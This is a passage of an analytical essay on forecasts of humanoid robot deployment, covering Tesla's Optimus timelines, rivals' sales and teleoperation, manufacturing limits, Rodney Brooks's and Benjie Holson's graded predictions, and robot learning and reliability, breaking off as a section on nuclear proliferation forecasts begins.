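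Reports differed on when Tesla would mass-produce Optimus, partly because they described different milestones. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Musk is aiming for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. In a wire report published by cash.ch as *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*, he said reaching that rate would probably take at least a year, and perhaps somewhat longer. A year was the earliest he thought likely, but ETV Bharat's headline presented it as a target.

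*特斯拉股东会实录* (史, 2026), a Chinese record of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the date for an Optimus robot that is both useful and made at scale. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* gives the same quarter. Musk did not promise that the Fremont line would be running at full capacity by then.

IBTimes Australia reports that Musk thought a million robots possible in 2027. To make that many, Tesla would have to average about 20,000 a week for the whole year. If output instead rose steadily from zero to 20,000 a week over 2027, the year's total would be about 520,000. If it grew by the same percentage every week, from 100 to 20,000, the total would be about 195,000. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Musk said in October that output would follow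 an S-curve with a shallow start, which is closer to the second pattern.

Tesla's target for delivering Optimus to outside customers slipped by about two years between April 2024 and October 2026. In April 2024 Musk thought that sales to other companies might begin within 20 months, by the end of 2025. In October 2026 he expected deliveries in about 14 months, around the end of 2027. The expected wait had therefore shortened by only six months in two and a half years, and at that pace Tesla would deliver the first robot in 2032. This extrapolates crudely from two statements, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, so deliveries will probably start before 2032. But the delay so far is a reason to doubt that they will start by the end of 2027.

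### Robots sold, robots at work and robots under remote control

Tesla's rivals have also missed dates. The companies are difficult to compare because "deployed" can describe a robot that has been sold but does no work, or one that works only while a person steers it.

Unitree leads in sales. It said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about a third of the world total that Denain and Rivière estimated for Epoch AI. Most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so sales are a poor measure of how useful the robots are. 1X, a company with Norwegian origins, makes a household humanoid called NEO. Its chief executive said in March 2025 that it would test robots in at least a few hundred homes that year. In October it began taking orders at $20,000 each, with a refundable $200 deposit and the first deliveries due in 2026. These deposits are weaker evidence of demand than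 completed sales, and repeat purchases would be stronger evidence than either.

Robots doing paid work are much rarer. Agility's humanoid, Digit, has carried plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 for GXO, a logistics company that pays a fee to use it. By November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 crates, a small workload of fewer than 300 per working day. Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 11 months. It put their running time at about 1,250 hours, which is less than a full-time employee works in a year.

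Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, has been more patient. In January 2026 it showed a production version of its humanoid, Atlas, and said the robots built that year would go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Hyundai plans to use Atlas to sort parts in its Georgia car factory from 2028 and to assemble components from 2030. These dates may slip too, but they leave two years between showing the production version and starting regular factory work.

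Teleoperation can make a robot seem more capable than it is. Optimus robots served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024 while people helped control them remotely. In 2025 Unitree's humanoids boxed each other on Chinese television while human teams directed them. 1X is open about its use of operators. If its NEO robot cannot do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which an employee wearing a headset guides it. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried NEO before it went on sale found that an operator controlled everything it did for her.

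The sessions in which operators control the robots remotely also give 1X recordings for training. But if a company reports only that it has 1,000 robots in homes, the public can't tell how much the robots do on their own. The company would also need to report how many hours of operator time they use. If each hour of housework takes an hour of an operator's time, the customer is in effect hiring a person to do the housework remotely.

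### A date as a chain of steps

To deliver a robot, a company has to complete several steps, and a delay in any one can delay the delivery. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being on time, and a delay in one makes delays in the others no more or less likely. The chance that all five are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or 33%. Every manager in the company could honestly say "my part will probably be ready", and the robot would still be late two times out of three. For an 80% chance of meeting the final date, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

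Exactly one late step is the most likely outcome, with a probability of 41%. If the steps follow one another and each late step adds six months, the average delay is six months (5 steps × 0.2 chance of being late × 6 months). Teams rarely make up for this by finishing early, because the next team may not be ready to start.

The steps are rarely independent. A shortage of skilled engineers could delay all five, and one good design decision could speed them all up. If the steps were always all late or all on time, the chance of meeting the date would be 80%, the same as for a single step. For most projects with these odds, the chance is probably between 33% and 80%.

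Musk's plan for Optimus has at least five steps of this kind. Tesla must settle the design of the hand. It needs its new AI5 chip, which should enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Its suppliers must make custom parts in quantity, its engineers must train the software, and the robot must keep working without engineers beside it. Musk told shareholders in December that this last step is much harder than building a demonstration robot.

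Some of these steps also depend on each other. Tesla collects driving data from millions of cars, but no such fleet of humanoids exists. According to Teslarati, Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. It therefore has to build thousands of robots before the software is finished, while parts of the hardware design are still changing. If the hand then turns out to need redesigning, Tesla may have to modify or replace robots it has already built.

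The number of parts makes a delay even more likely. Musk says that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts and that the slowest one will limit how fast production can go. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all of them arriving on time would be only about 37%. This calculation exaggerates the risk, because real suppliers each deliver many parts, but it shows why a car maker with many existing suppliers can struggle to build a product for which almost no suppliers exist.

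### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They thought it happens because people imagine the steps of their plan and neglect how comparable projects turned out. A plan describes how things are supposed to go, and nobody can list every way it might go wrong.

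In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a test of this with 37 students who were finishing a thesis. The students expected to need 34 days on average, but only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They took 55 days on average, which was longer than the 49 days they had estimated if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

These students had nothing to sell, so the study shows that forecasts can be badly optimistic even when no one intends to mislead. It is weaker evidence about robot companies, which employ professional planners and can learn from earlier delays. But these companies are attempting something no one has done before, so they have fewer past projects to learn from.

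The usual remedy is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and adjust. For Optimus, these cases include Tesla's earlier dates for production and outside sales and Musk's dates for self-driving cars, all of which slipped repeatedly. A forecaster using them would put the first outside delivery well after 2027, then move the estimate earlier to account for the new production line. How far to move it is a matter of judgement, but Musk would need a good argument that this date is different from the earlier ones.

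### Why companies announce early dates

Tesla, like other companies, wants to attract investors and hurry suppliers, but it also has a particular reason to want people to believe in Optimus. Its profit fell 43% to $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Musk told shareholders in December that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of revenue, which he called a rough guess.

None of this shows that Musk or anyone else gives dates they don't believe. Optimistic forecasts can dominate an industry even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 founders estimate when a household robot will be ready, and their answers are spread evenly from 2028 to 2036. If the true date is 2032, their average is right. But if investors fund only the five with the earliest dates, every funded company will be late.

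Some evidence suggests that Tesla takes its own plans seriously. IBTimes Australia cites the September supply-chain reports that Tesla had ordered parts for about 15,000 robots in 2026, which would be a large expense if it didn't plan to build them. Musk has also given warnings that don't help the share price, writing in July that production would be "extremely slow at first". The pay package that shareholders approved in 2025 includes a target of a million robots delivered, so he has a reason to build them as well as to promise them.

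Enthusiasm and salesmanship both make a founder's delivery date too early, so investors should discount it whichever is the cause. 史 reports that before Musk spoke at the December meeting, Tesla's general counsel warned that the company's forecasts might prove wrong and that it accepted no duty to update them. Lawyers for any listed American company would say much the same, but the warning fairly describes how reliable such a date is.

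### How many humanoids factories could make

Even a robot that worked perfectly would take years to reach most of the people who wanted one. Manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and if production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 16 million in 2030. However, Denain and Rivière consider four-legged robots a better guide to growth. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of those in 2025, mostly for jobs such as inspection and security, and production was doubling every ten months.

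Their limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year is based on gearbox production. The robot they used for the calculation has six planetary gearboxes, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh, and four cycloidal gearboxes, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, and each supply is enough for about 500,000 robots. Camera and battery production could support far more.

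Tesla plans to build a million robots a year at Fremont, twice that limit. Optimus may use different gearboxes, but its hands make it more likely that the shortage will affect it. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current version has roughly 50 actuators (the motor units that move a joint) per hand, and say demand for gearboxes per robot could triple or more if much of the industry built such complex hands. But gearboxes are far easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese firms are investing heavily in them. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

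Their main scenario, in which demand surges at the end of 2027, happens to fit Musk's timetable. They expect the whole world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, a fifth of what Tesla alone hopes to make around that time or somewhat later. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Partly for that reason, they call only 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by that date. They think anything above 15 million a year would take unusual luck and probably simpler robot hands.

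To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. Converting an old car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, much less than building a new one, so Tesla probably saved a lot of time by choosing to reuse its Model S and Model X space.

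These figures rule out some forecasts that sound modest. One chief executive has claimed that 10% of American households will have a humanoid by 2030. That would take at least 13 million robots, since the United States has more than 130 million households. If world production doubled every nine months from 2025, manufacturers would make about 2.7 million humanoids in total by the end of 2030. If production instead rose steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, they would make just under 5 million in those three years. Only doubling every six months would produce enough, about 22 million, and 60% of those would have to go to American homes.

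Denain and Rivière's own figures could also be wrong. Their growth rates come from wars in which governments could order factories to switch products. They also left out the possibility that robots would help build more robots, which could speed up production considerably after the first few million. They didn't forecast when robots will be able to do most manual work, so 1.5 to 3 million is an estimate of what industry could produce if the engineers succeed by the end of 2027.

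### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

Sceptics have also been wrong about humanoids. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find products that customers wanted. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* counts this prediction as a miss. Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid companies in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier.

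The writers had expected investors to wait for evidence that the robots were useful, but investors paid for the chance that the methods behind language models would produce a general-purpose robot. The prediction confused whether humanoids will work commercially with whether people will keep funding attempts to find out. The writers still think their doubts about commercial success may prove right. The reverse mistake is to treat Figure's valuation as evidence that its robots are nearly ready, when it mainly shows how much a small number of investors are willing to bet.

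Early in 2024, the investment bank Goldman Sachs also raised its forecast for the humanoid market in 2035, from $6 billion to $38 billion. It now expected 1.4 million robots to be shipped in 2035, partly because the cost of making them had fallen faster than its analysts expected. Such a large revision within about 15 months shows how uncertain the first figure was, and nobody knows yet whether the second is more accurate. If Tesla reaches its planned production rate at Fremont in 2028, that one factory will be making about 70% as many humanoids a year as Goldman forecast for the whole world in 2035.

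## Tests of the sceptics: Rodney Brooks and Benjie Holson

Sceptics' forecasts get less scrutiny than Musk's, perhaps because people are less interested in checking that something hasn't happened. Rodney Brooks and Benjie Holson have made theirs unusually easy to check. Brooks has graded his dated predictions every year since he published them in 2018, and in 2025 Holson published a list of chores he thought were just beyond what robots could do.

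Brooks and Holson both build robots for a living. Brooks began working on humanoids at MIT in 1992 and co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. His current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and Holson worked with him there before moving to OpenAI. Brooks therefore competes with humanoid makers for funding. Investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels if humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years.

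### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled each prediction "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. As the dates pass, he marks each prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic, and he never edits the original wording.

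| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas |
| A driverless taxi that stops anywhere within part of one big US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo comes close in San Francisco, with remote help |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
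| The next big thing in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | In the lab no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | In the lab no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration |
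| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks knows of no solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | In the lab no earlier than 2026, on sale no earlier than 2030, affordable no earlier than 2035 | Brooks knew of no demonstration in July 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Not yet due |

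In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he graded seven more predictions before their deadlines because he thought the outcomes were already clear. That left 19 open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime".

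"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is true if the event happens in 2028 or later, or never happens. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have an almost perfect record. A prediction of this kind can also be correct but too optimistic. Brooks's prediction about robots for the elderly counts as correct, although he now thinks they are much further away than 2028.

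A "by" prediction fails if the event has not happened by the given date, and two of Brooks's predictions about spaceflight failed this way. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but the second, Boeing, did not do so until 2024. He also expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, but one of the two companies that offered them is still building new vehicles and the other paused its flights in January.

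Brooks still deserves credit for disagreeing with the industry in 2018, when executives were promising driverless cars within about three years. But a forecaster who said "not this year" every year would also have beaten those executives. Brooks didn't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate his Brier score and compare it with that forecaster's.

Brooks says his biggest surprise was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of about 38% a year. He also did not foresee language models specifically, only that some big new idea would take over by 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers about it. His grade for that prediction is generous, because he wrote "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep neural networks.

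Brooks also nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. This was sensible, but it means his record covers only subjects he felt confident about.

### The trouble with grading yourself

In January 2025 Brooks added a fourth grade, "hemming and hawing", for when something seems to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but only because people are quietly helping the machine. The same day, he noted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He did not concede that he had been wrong, because remote workers sometimes advise the cars.

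The grade addresses a real problem, since hidden operators make robots look more capable than they are. But Brooks has not applied his standard consistently. In July 2026 he relaxed the test for his fifty-city prediction so that services like Waymo's would count, explaining that the world had changed since he made the prediction, though he still expected to be right. If he applied the relaxed test to his prediction about a single city, that prediction would probably have failed in 2024, eight years early. His other defence is that Waymo picks the stopping places and rarely drops him at his own door. An outside judge might accept this or might count the prediction as wrong.

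Brooks can also be too hard on himself. He marked his prediction about conversational agents as too optimistic, but by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct. The larger problem is that Brooks wrote the questions, interprets them and announces the results, which few people could do without some bias.

### Why Brooks doubts that humanoids will become dexterous

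In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (March 2025), Brooks wrote that the dexterity of deployed robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He added that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invented new types of mechanical system. These predictions are harder to score than those he made in 2018, because "pathetic" has no resolution criterion. He has since said that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. If a robot did most chores at a third of human speed, judges would disagree about whether it was pathetic or revolutionary.

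Brooks bases his argument in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* on the sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match out of a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After they numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

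The film shows how much people depend on touch, but it doesn't show that robots must depend on it too. The woman had learned to handle matches when her fingertips had feeling, whereas a robot could learn with cameras from the start. One reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and that her dexterity is far below what factory work or nursing requires.

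Second, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Neural networks learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures while keeping the details people need. No such technology exists for touch. When he wrote the essay in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids on videos of people doing chores, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

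Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that sets the next movement directly from what the sensors detect now. People often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so he thinks a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. His third, more radical argument is that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but he admits this may be wrong.

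The history of language models is a good reason to doubt this. Many researchers used to believe that a machine could not master language without experiencing the world that words describe. Brooks concedes that language models did far better without that experience than anyone expected. Cameras might similarly make up for a robot's missing sense of touch.

His safety argument depends on physics instead. Most walking humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to move their legs very fast when they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, the legs may still be swinging and can badly injure someone. People who have stood safely beside a small humanoid may assume that a large one is similar, but a robot twice as tall, wide and deep has 2³ = 8 times the mass. The energy of a fall grows even faster than that, because it is

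*E* = *mgh*

where *m* is the mass, *g* the strength of gravity and *h* the height from which the mass falls. With eight times the mass and twice the height, the energy is 16 times as great. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

Companies seem to take the danger seriously. Understanding AI reports that Agility keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers and plans to let them out once they can slow or stop when a person comes near. 1X has made its household robot light and soft, but is excluding families with young children from this year's tests. Many other companies have replaced their robots' legs with wheels. Brooks expects the successful robots to have wheels and simple grippers but still be called humanoids, which could make it even harder to agree on whether he was right.

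Brooks sometimes overstates his case. In January 2026 he wrote that anyone who believed the chief executives of many humanoid companies had to accept, among other things, that their robots had done no practical work, could not get up after a fall and could not recharge themselves. By then Agility's robots had moved 100,000 crates, Unitree's could get up on their own, and the Chinese company UBTech had shown a humanoid changing its own battery, though none of this shows that the robots were dexterous.

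### Four speeds of change

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that forecasters go wrong by confusing four processes. A new research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads far faster. Brooks noticed that the share of AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses promoting AI agents rose from none to nearly all in about a year. Large-scale deployment takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. A technology needs over 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape the economy.

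Brooks's example for hardware is the driverless car. In 1987 he heard a talk about one that drove on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and in 2026 Waymo's cars were still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco. For software he cites Linux, an operating system that programmers began developing in 1991 and Microsoft adopted only in 2012.

Brooks drew these rules of thumb from examples he chose, and others fit less well. ChatGPT, for instance, had about 100 million weekly users a year after its launch. He could fairly reply that trying a chatbot is easier than reorganising a business around one, but then the answer depends on what counts as deployment. Falcon 9, which surprised Brooks, is a useful guide to how fast complicated hardware can spread. If humanoid production grew by 38% a year from 16,000 in 2025, it would reach about 80,000 in 2030,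 far fewer than Denain and Rivière think factories could make if demand surged.

### Holson's household olympics

In September 2025 Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set robots 15 chores, most of which an eight-year-old could do. A competition of kickboxing robots had disappointed him because he thought people wanted robots to do housework. He demonstrated each chore himself.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
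| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door and go through |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick the right key from a ring and use it |
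| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-poo bag | Peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working without a remote operator. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

Holson chose tasks that he thought would defeat the usual method of training a network on recordings of a teleoperated robot. Robots trained this way had no sense of touch, could do little more with their fingers than open and close them, and were accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres. That is good enough for handling towels, but he expected tasks with keys and peanut butter to need more. Brooks quoted this list of weaknesses in his essay and said he completely agreed.

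Holson expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest in a year to a year and a half, although he expected the dress shirt to take 3 to 10 years. A team from IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October with a robot that got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. In December, three and a half months after the challenge, Physical Intelligence announced that it had completed most of the remaining tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that the company did this by giving its latest model extra training on the tasks.

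Understanding AI counts 10 tasks and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11. Some robots did altered versions of a task, such as peeling an orange with a tool, and the two may have counted these differently.

Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, but each had a camera on its wrist, close enough to show the bread squashing under the knife, and the network could estimate the force from the image. This counts against both Holson's and Brooks's arguments about touch, at least for spreading peanut butter. A camera does not help a robot find keys in a pocket, because the keys are out of view.

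The robots were still unreliable and slow. They succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The sock task alone required about eight hours of training data. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. His contest also rewards a single good video, which a robot that fails half the time can produce in an afternoon.

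The results changed his forecast. He used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, which would be 2032. Like most of Brooks's dates, this is a "no earlier than" forecast and cannot turn out too early. He moved it because he had expected a long wait before a robot did anything useful in a home even as a demonstration. But he still expects a slow road from video to product. Waymo's project was driving on public roads in 2009, he points out, and he could not buy a ride until 2024. (People in Phoenix could in 2020, which would make the delay 11 years instead of 15.)

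In January 2026 Holson said in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that the robots had been about a year and three months faster than he expected, and he set 15 harder tasks. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, throwing a yo-yo, sorting a hand of cards, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Another is putting on a duvet cover within 46 minutes, ten times as long as Holson takes. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the tasks, although Figure's home trials did include bed-making. Holson gave no dates this time and said he was less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

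### How the robots learn

Physical Intelligence's software is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start from a network already trained on huge amounts of text and pictures. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the written instruction, into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, combines these lists to produce the next stretch of movement, often about a second long. The robot carries it out, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

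To teach a task, an operator steers the robot while a computer records what the cameras see and how the operator moves the arms. Let *oₜ* be the images at moment *t*, *aₜ* the operator's movement and *l* the instruction. If the network's own choice of movement is *π*(*oₜ*, *l*), the simplest form of training adjusts the network until the average of

(*aₜ* − *π*(*oₜ*, *l*))²

over all the recordings is as small as possible. Many newer models use a more elaborate formula, because the average of "go left around the cup" and "go right around the cup" is to hit the cup.

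The earlier training on text and pictures saves a lot of work. Holson says it gives the network some idea of what a teapot is and why someone might fill it, so the demonstrations only have to teach the movements.

When a robot learns by copying operators, a small error can take it into a position that no operator demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a chore takes 100 short movements and each has a 0.65% chance of an error that ruins the attempt. The robot would succeed 52% of the time (0.9935¹⁰⁰). For 99% success, the chance of error per movement would have to fall to 0.01%, or 65 times lower. One remedy is to let the robot practise and reward it for success. Physical Intelligence introduced a method for this in November 2025.

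### The 100,000-year data gap

The estimate by Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, that a person would need 100,000 years to read a language model's training text is easy to reproduce. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software splits text. At three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, this takes

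15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes

or about 89,000 years of reading day and night.

A robot company might conclude that it needs 100,000 years of recordings, which is 876 million hours. All the humanoids made in 2025, recording useful work for eight hours a day, would take about 19 years to collect that much. A million robots working the same hours would take less than four months, so companies could gather the data quickly if robots became common.

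The comparison between reading and moving is also unreliable, because the variety of the data matters more than the hours or the bytes, and nobody knows how much variety a robot needs. Understanding AI notes that a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day. Fifteen trillion tokens come to roughly 60 terabytes of text, so one robot could match a language model's training data, measured in bytes, in two months. Most of its recordings would be nearly identical pictures of the same kitchen, so this estimate is no more sensible than the 100,000 years. Holson says that each step towards handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data.

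Simulation is one way to give robots more experience. A computer that runs 10,000 simulated robots at ten times normal speed produces 100,000 years of experience in a year. This has worked very well for running and dancing because, as the robot maker Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." It works less well for picking up a pillow or a bag of crisps, because these change shape in ways that programmers struggle to model.

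Video of people is even cheaper. According to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*, adding human videos to its training roughly doubled the performance of Physical Intelligence's model in situations that only those videos covered. In August 2026 the startup Generalist said its model could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim about learning from a single video. These are the companies' own results, and video still doesn't record the forces involved, which is Brooks's concern.

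Goldberg favours using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they could collect data as they work. A customer quoted on Physical Intelligence's website reports clear improvements with each version of the model in real deployments. Getting started is difficult because few customers will want a robot that fails half the time, which limits the data it can collect. Companies can get round this by having remote operators finish the work, as 1X plans to, but then they have to pay the operators to get the data.

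### How reliable robots were in 2026

Physical Intelligence's 52% is close to the 56% that Figure reported from unfamiliar homes, but each company chose and scored its own tasks. In the X2Real simulation, the success rate fell by more than a third when testers changed the scenes. That drop is a better guide to how a new home affects a robot's performance, though real kitchens may be harder or easier than simulated ones.

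A robot that fails about half the time is far from useful. If a household asks for 20 chores a day, a robot that succeeds 52% of the time fails at nearly ten of them. To fail only once a week, it would need to succeed about 99.3% of the time. The problem is worse when chores depend on each other, since three steps in a row at 52% each would all succeed only 14% of the time.

This kind of reliability takes far less testing to measure than the safety of driverless cars. By the rule Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 300 chores in a row without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that a robot fails at most 1% of the time. At five minutes a chore, the test would take 25 hours. A company with a robot this reliable would have a strong reason to let outsiders run the test and publish the result.

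Hardware limits reliability too. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needed 10 minutes to cool down. That leaves it idle 40% to 67% of the time. By contrast, one of Brooks's old Sawyer robots, which has an arm but no legs, had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years of continuous operation, when an Oregon factory retired it in 2025. Engineers have long been able to make reliable robots for narrow jobs, but they have not yet made one that is both reliable and versatile.

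At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human and less than half the previous year's best time. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the non-sporting events were the real test. In those events, robots had trouble with small things, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted, and the hardest part was noticing that something had gone wrong.

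Forecasters don't agree on what such evidence means for jobs. A Metaculus question about how many labourers and movers will work in the United States lists *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's April 2026 review of robot capabilities, as a reason for more uncertainty, not as a reason to expect fewer jobs.

### Does the history of robotics still apply?

Some people argue that the long delays of past robots are no longer a good guide to future ones, because the cause of those delays has gone away. Engineers used to program or train each robot for one job in one place, and a change of lighting could make it fail. At a trade fair in March 2026, Generalist showed a robot putting a phone in its box and taking it out again, after a few days' preparation and with no training in the hall itself. Roboticists told Understanding AI that this impressed them more than anything else there. The roboticists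 Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write of "a real breakthrough". Folding a shirt, which seemed nearly impossible five years ago, is now routine.

Holson's experience supports this view, since he is an expert who chose tasks to defeat the current method and was still too pessimistic. Researchers who expected AI to need until 2050 to match the best students in the Putnam contest were also too pessimistic. If general-purpose AI keeps improving and robots can use it, old robots may be no better a guide to future ones than old chess programs were to ChatGPT.

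The other side replies that people have always had reasons to think this time was different. Brooks still has a slide from a 1998 talk with much the same sales pitch for humanoids that companies use today. Tellex and Watkins, though enthusiastic, say that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. The cars could already drive themselves most of the time, but rare situations, regulation and the work of running a fleet delayed them. Better AI would help humanoids handle rare situations, but it would do little about hot motors, worn cables or the energy of a fall.

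The two sides are partly talking about different dates, one for when robots can do a task and the other for when they are deployed to do it. The history of robotics has become a poor guide to the first, at least for short tasks that a company can demonstrate hundreds of times. It may still be a good guide to the wait between demonstration and deployment. Counting from Physical Intelligence's results in December 2025, Brooks's usual minimum of ten years would put deployment at the end of 2035 at the earliest, and the 13 years that driverless cars took would put it in 2038. Holson's "at least six" years gives an earlier date, but it is consistent with both because it is a minimum.

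These estimates assume that a robot that succeeds 52% of the time counts as a convincing demonstration. If it doesn't, the wait has not yet begun. The estimates could also be too late, because a household robot that drops a sock does far less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian, so companies may be able to sell robots while they are still unreliable. This reasoning would apply to a light robot on wheels, but not to a full-size walking humanoid that helps an old person out of the bath.

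## Forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons

Forecasters who looked mainly at technical ability predicted far too many nuclear states. Many countries have been able to build nuclear weapons since the 1950s, but only ten ever did. Robot companies, unlike most of these governments, generally want to sell whatever they can build.

### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963, after years of fruitless talks in Geneva, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20." He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "a world in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963).

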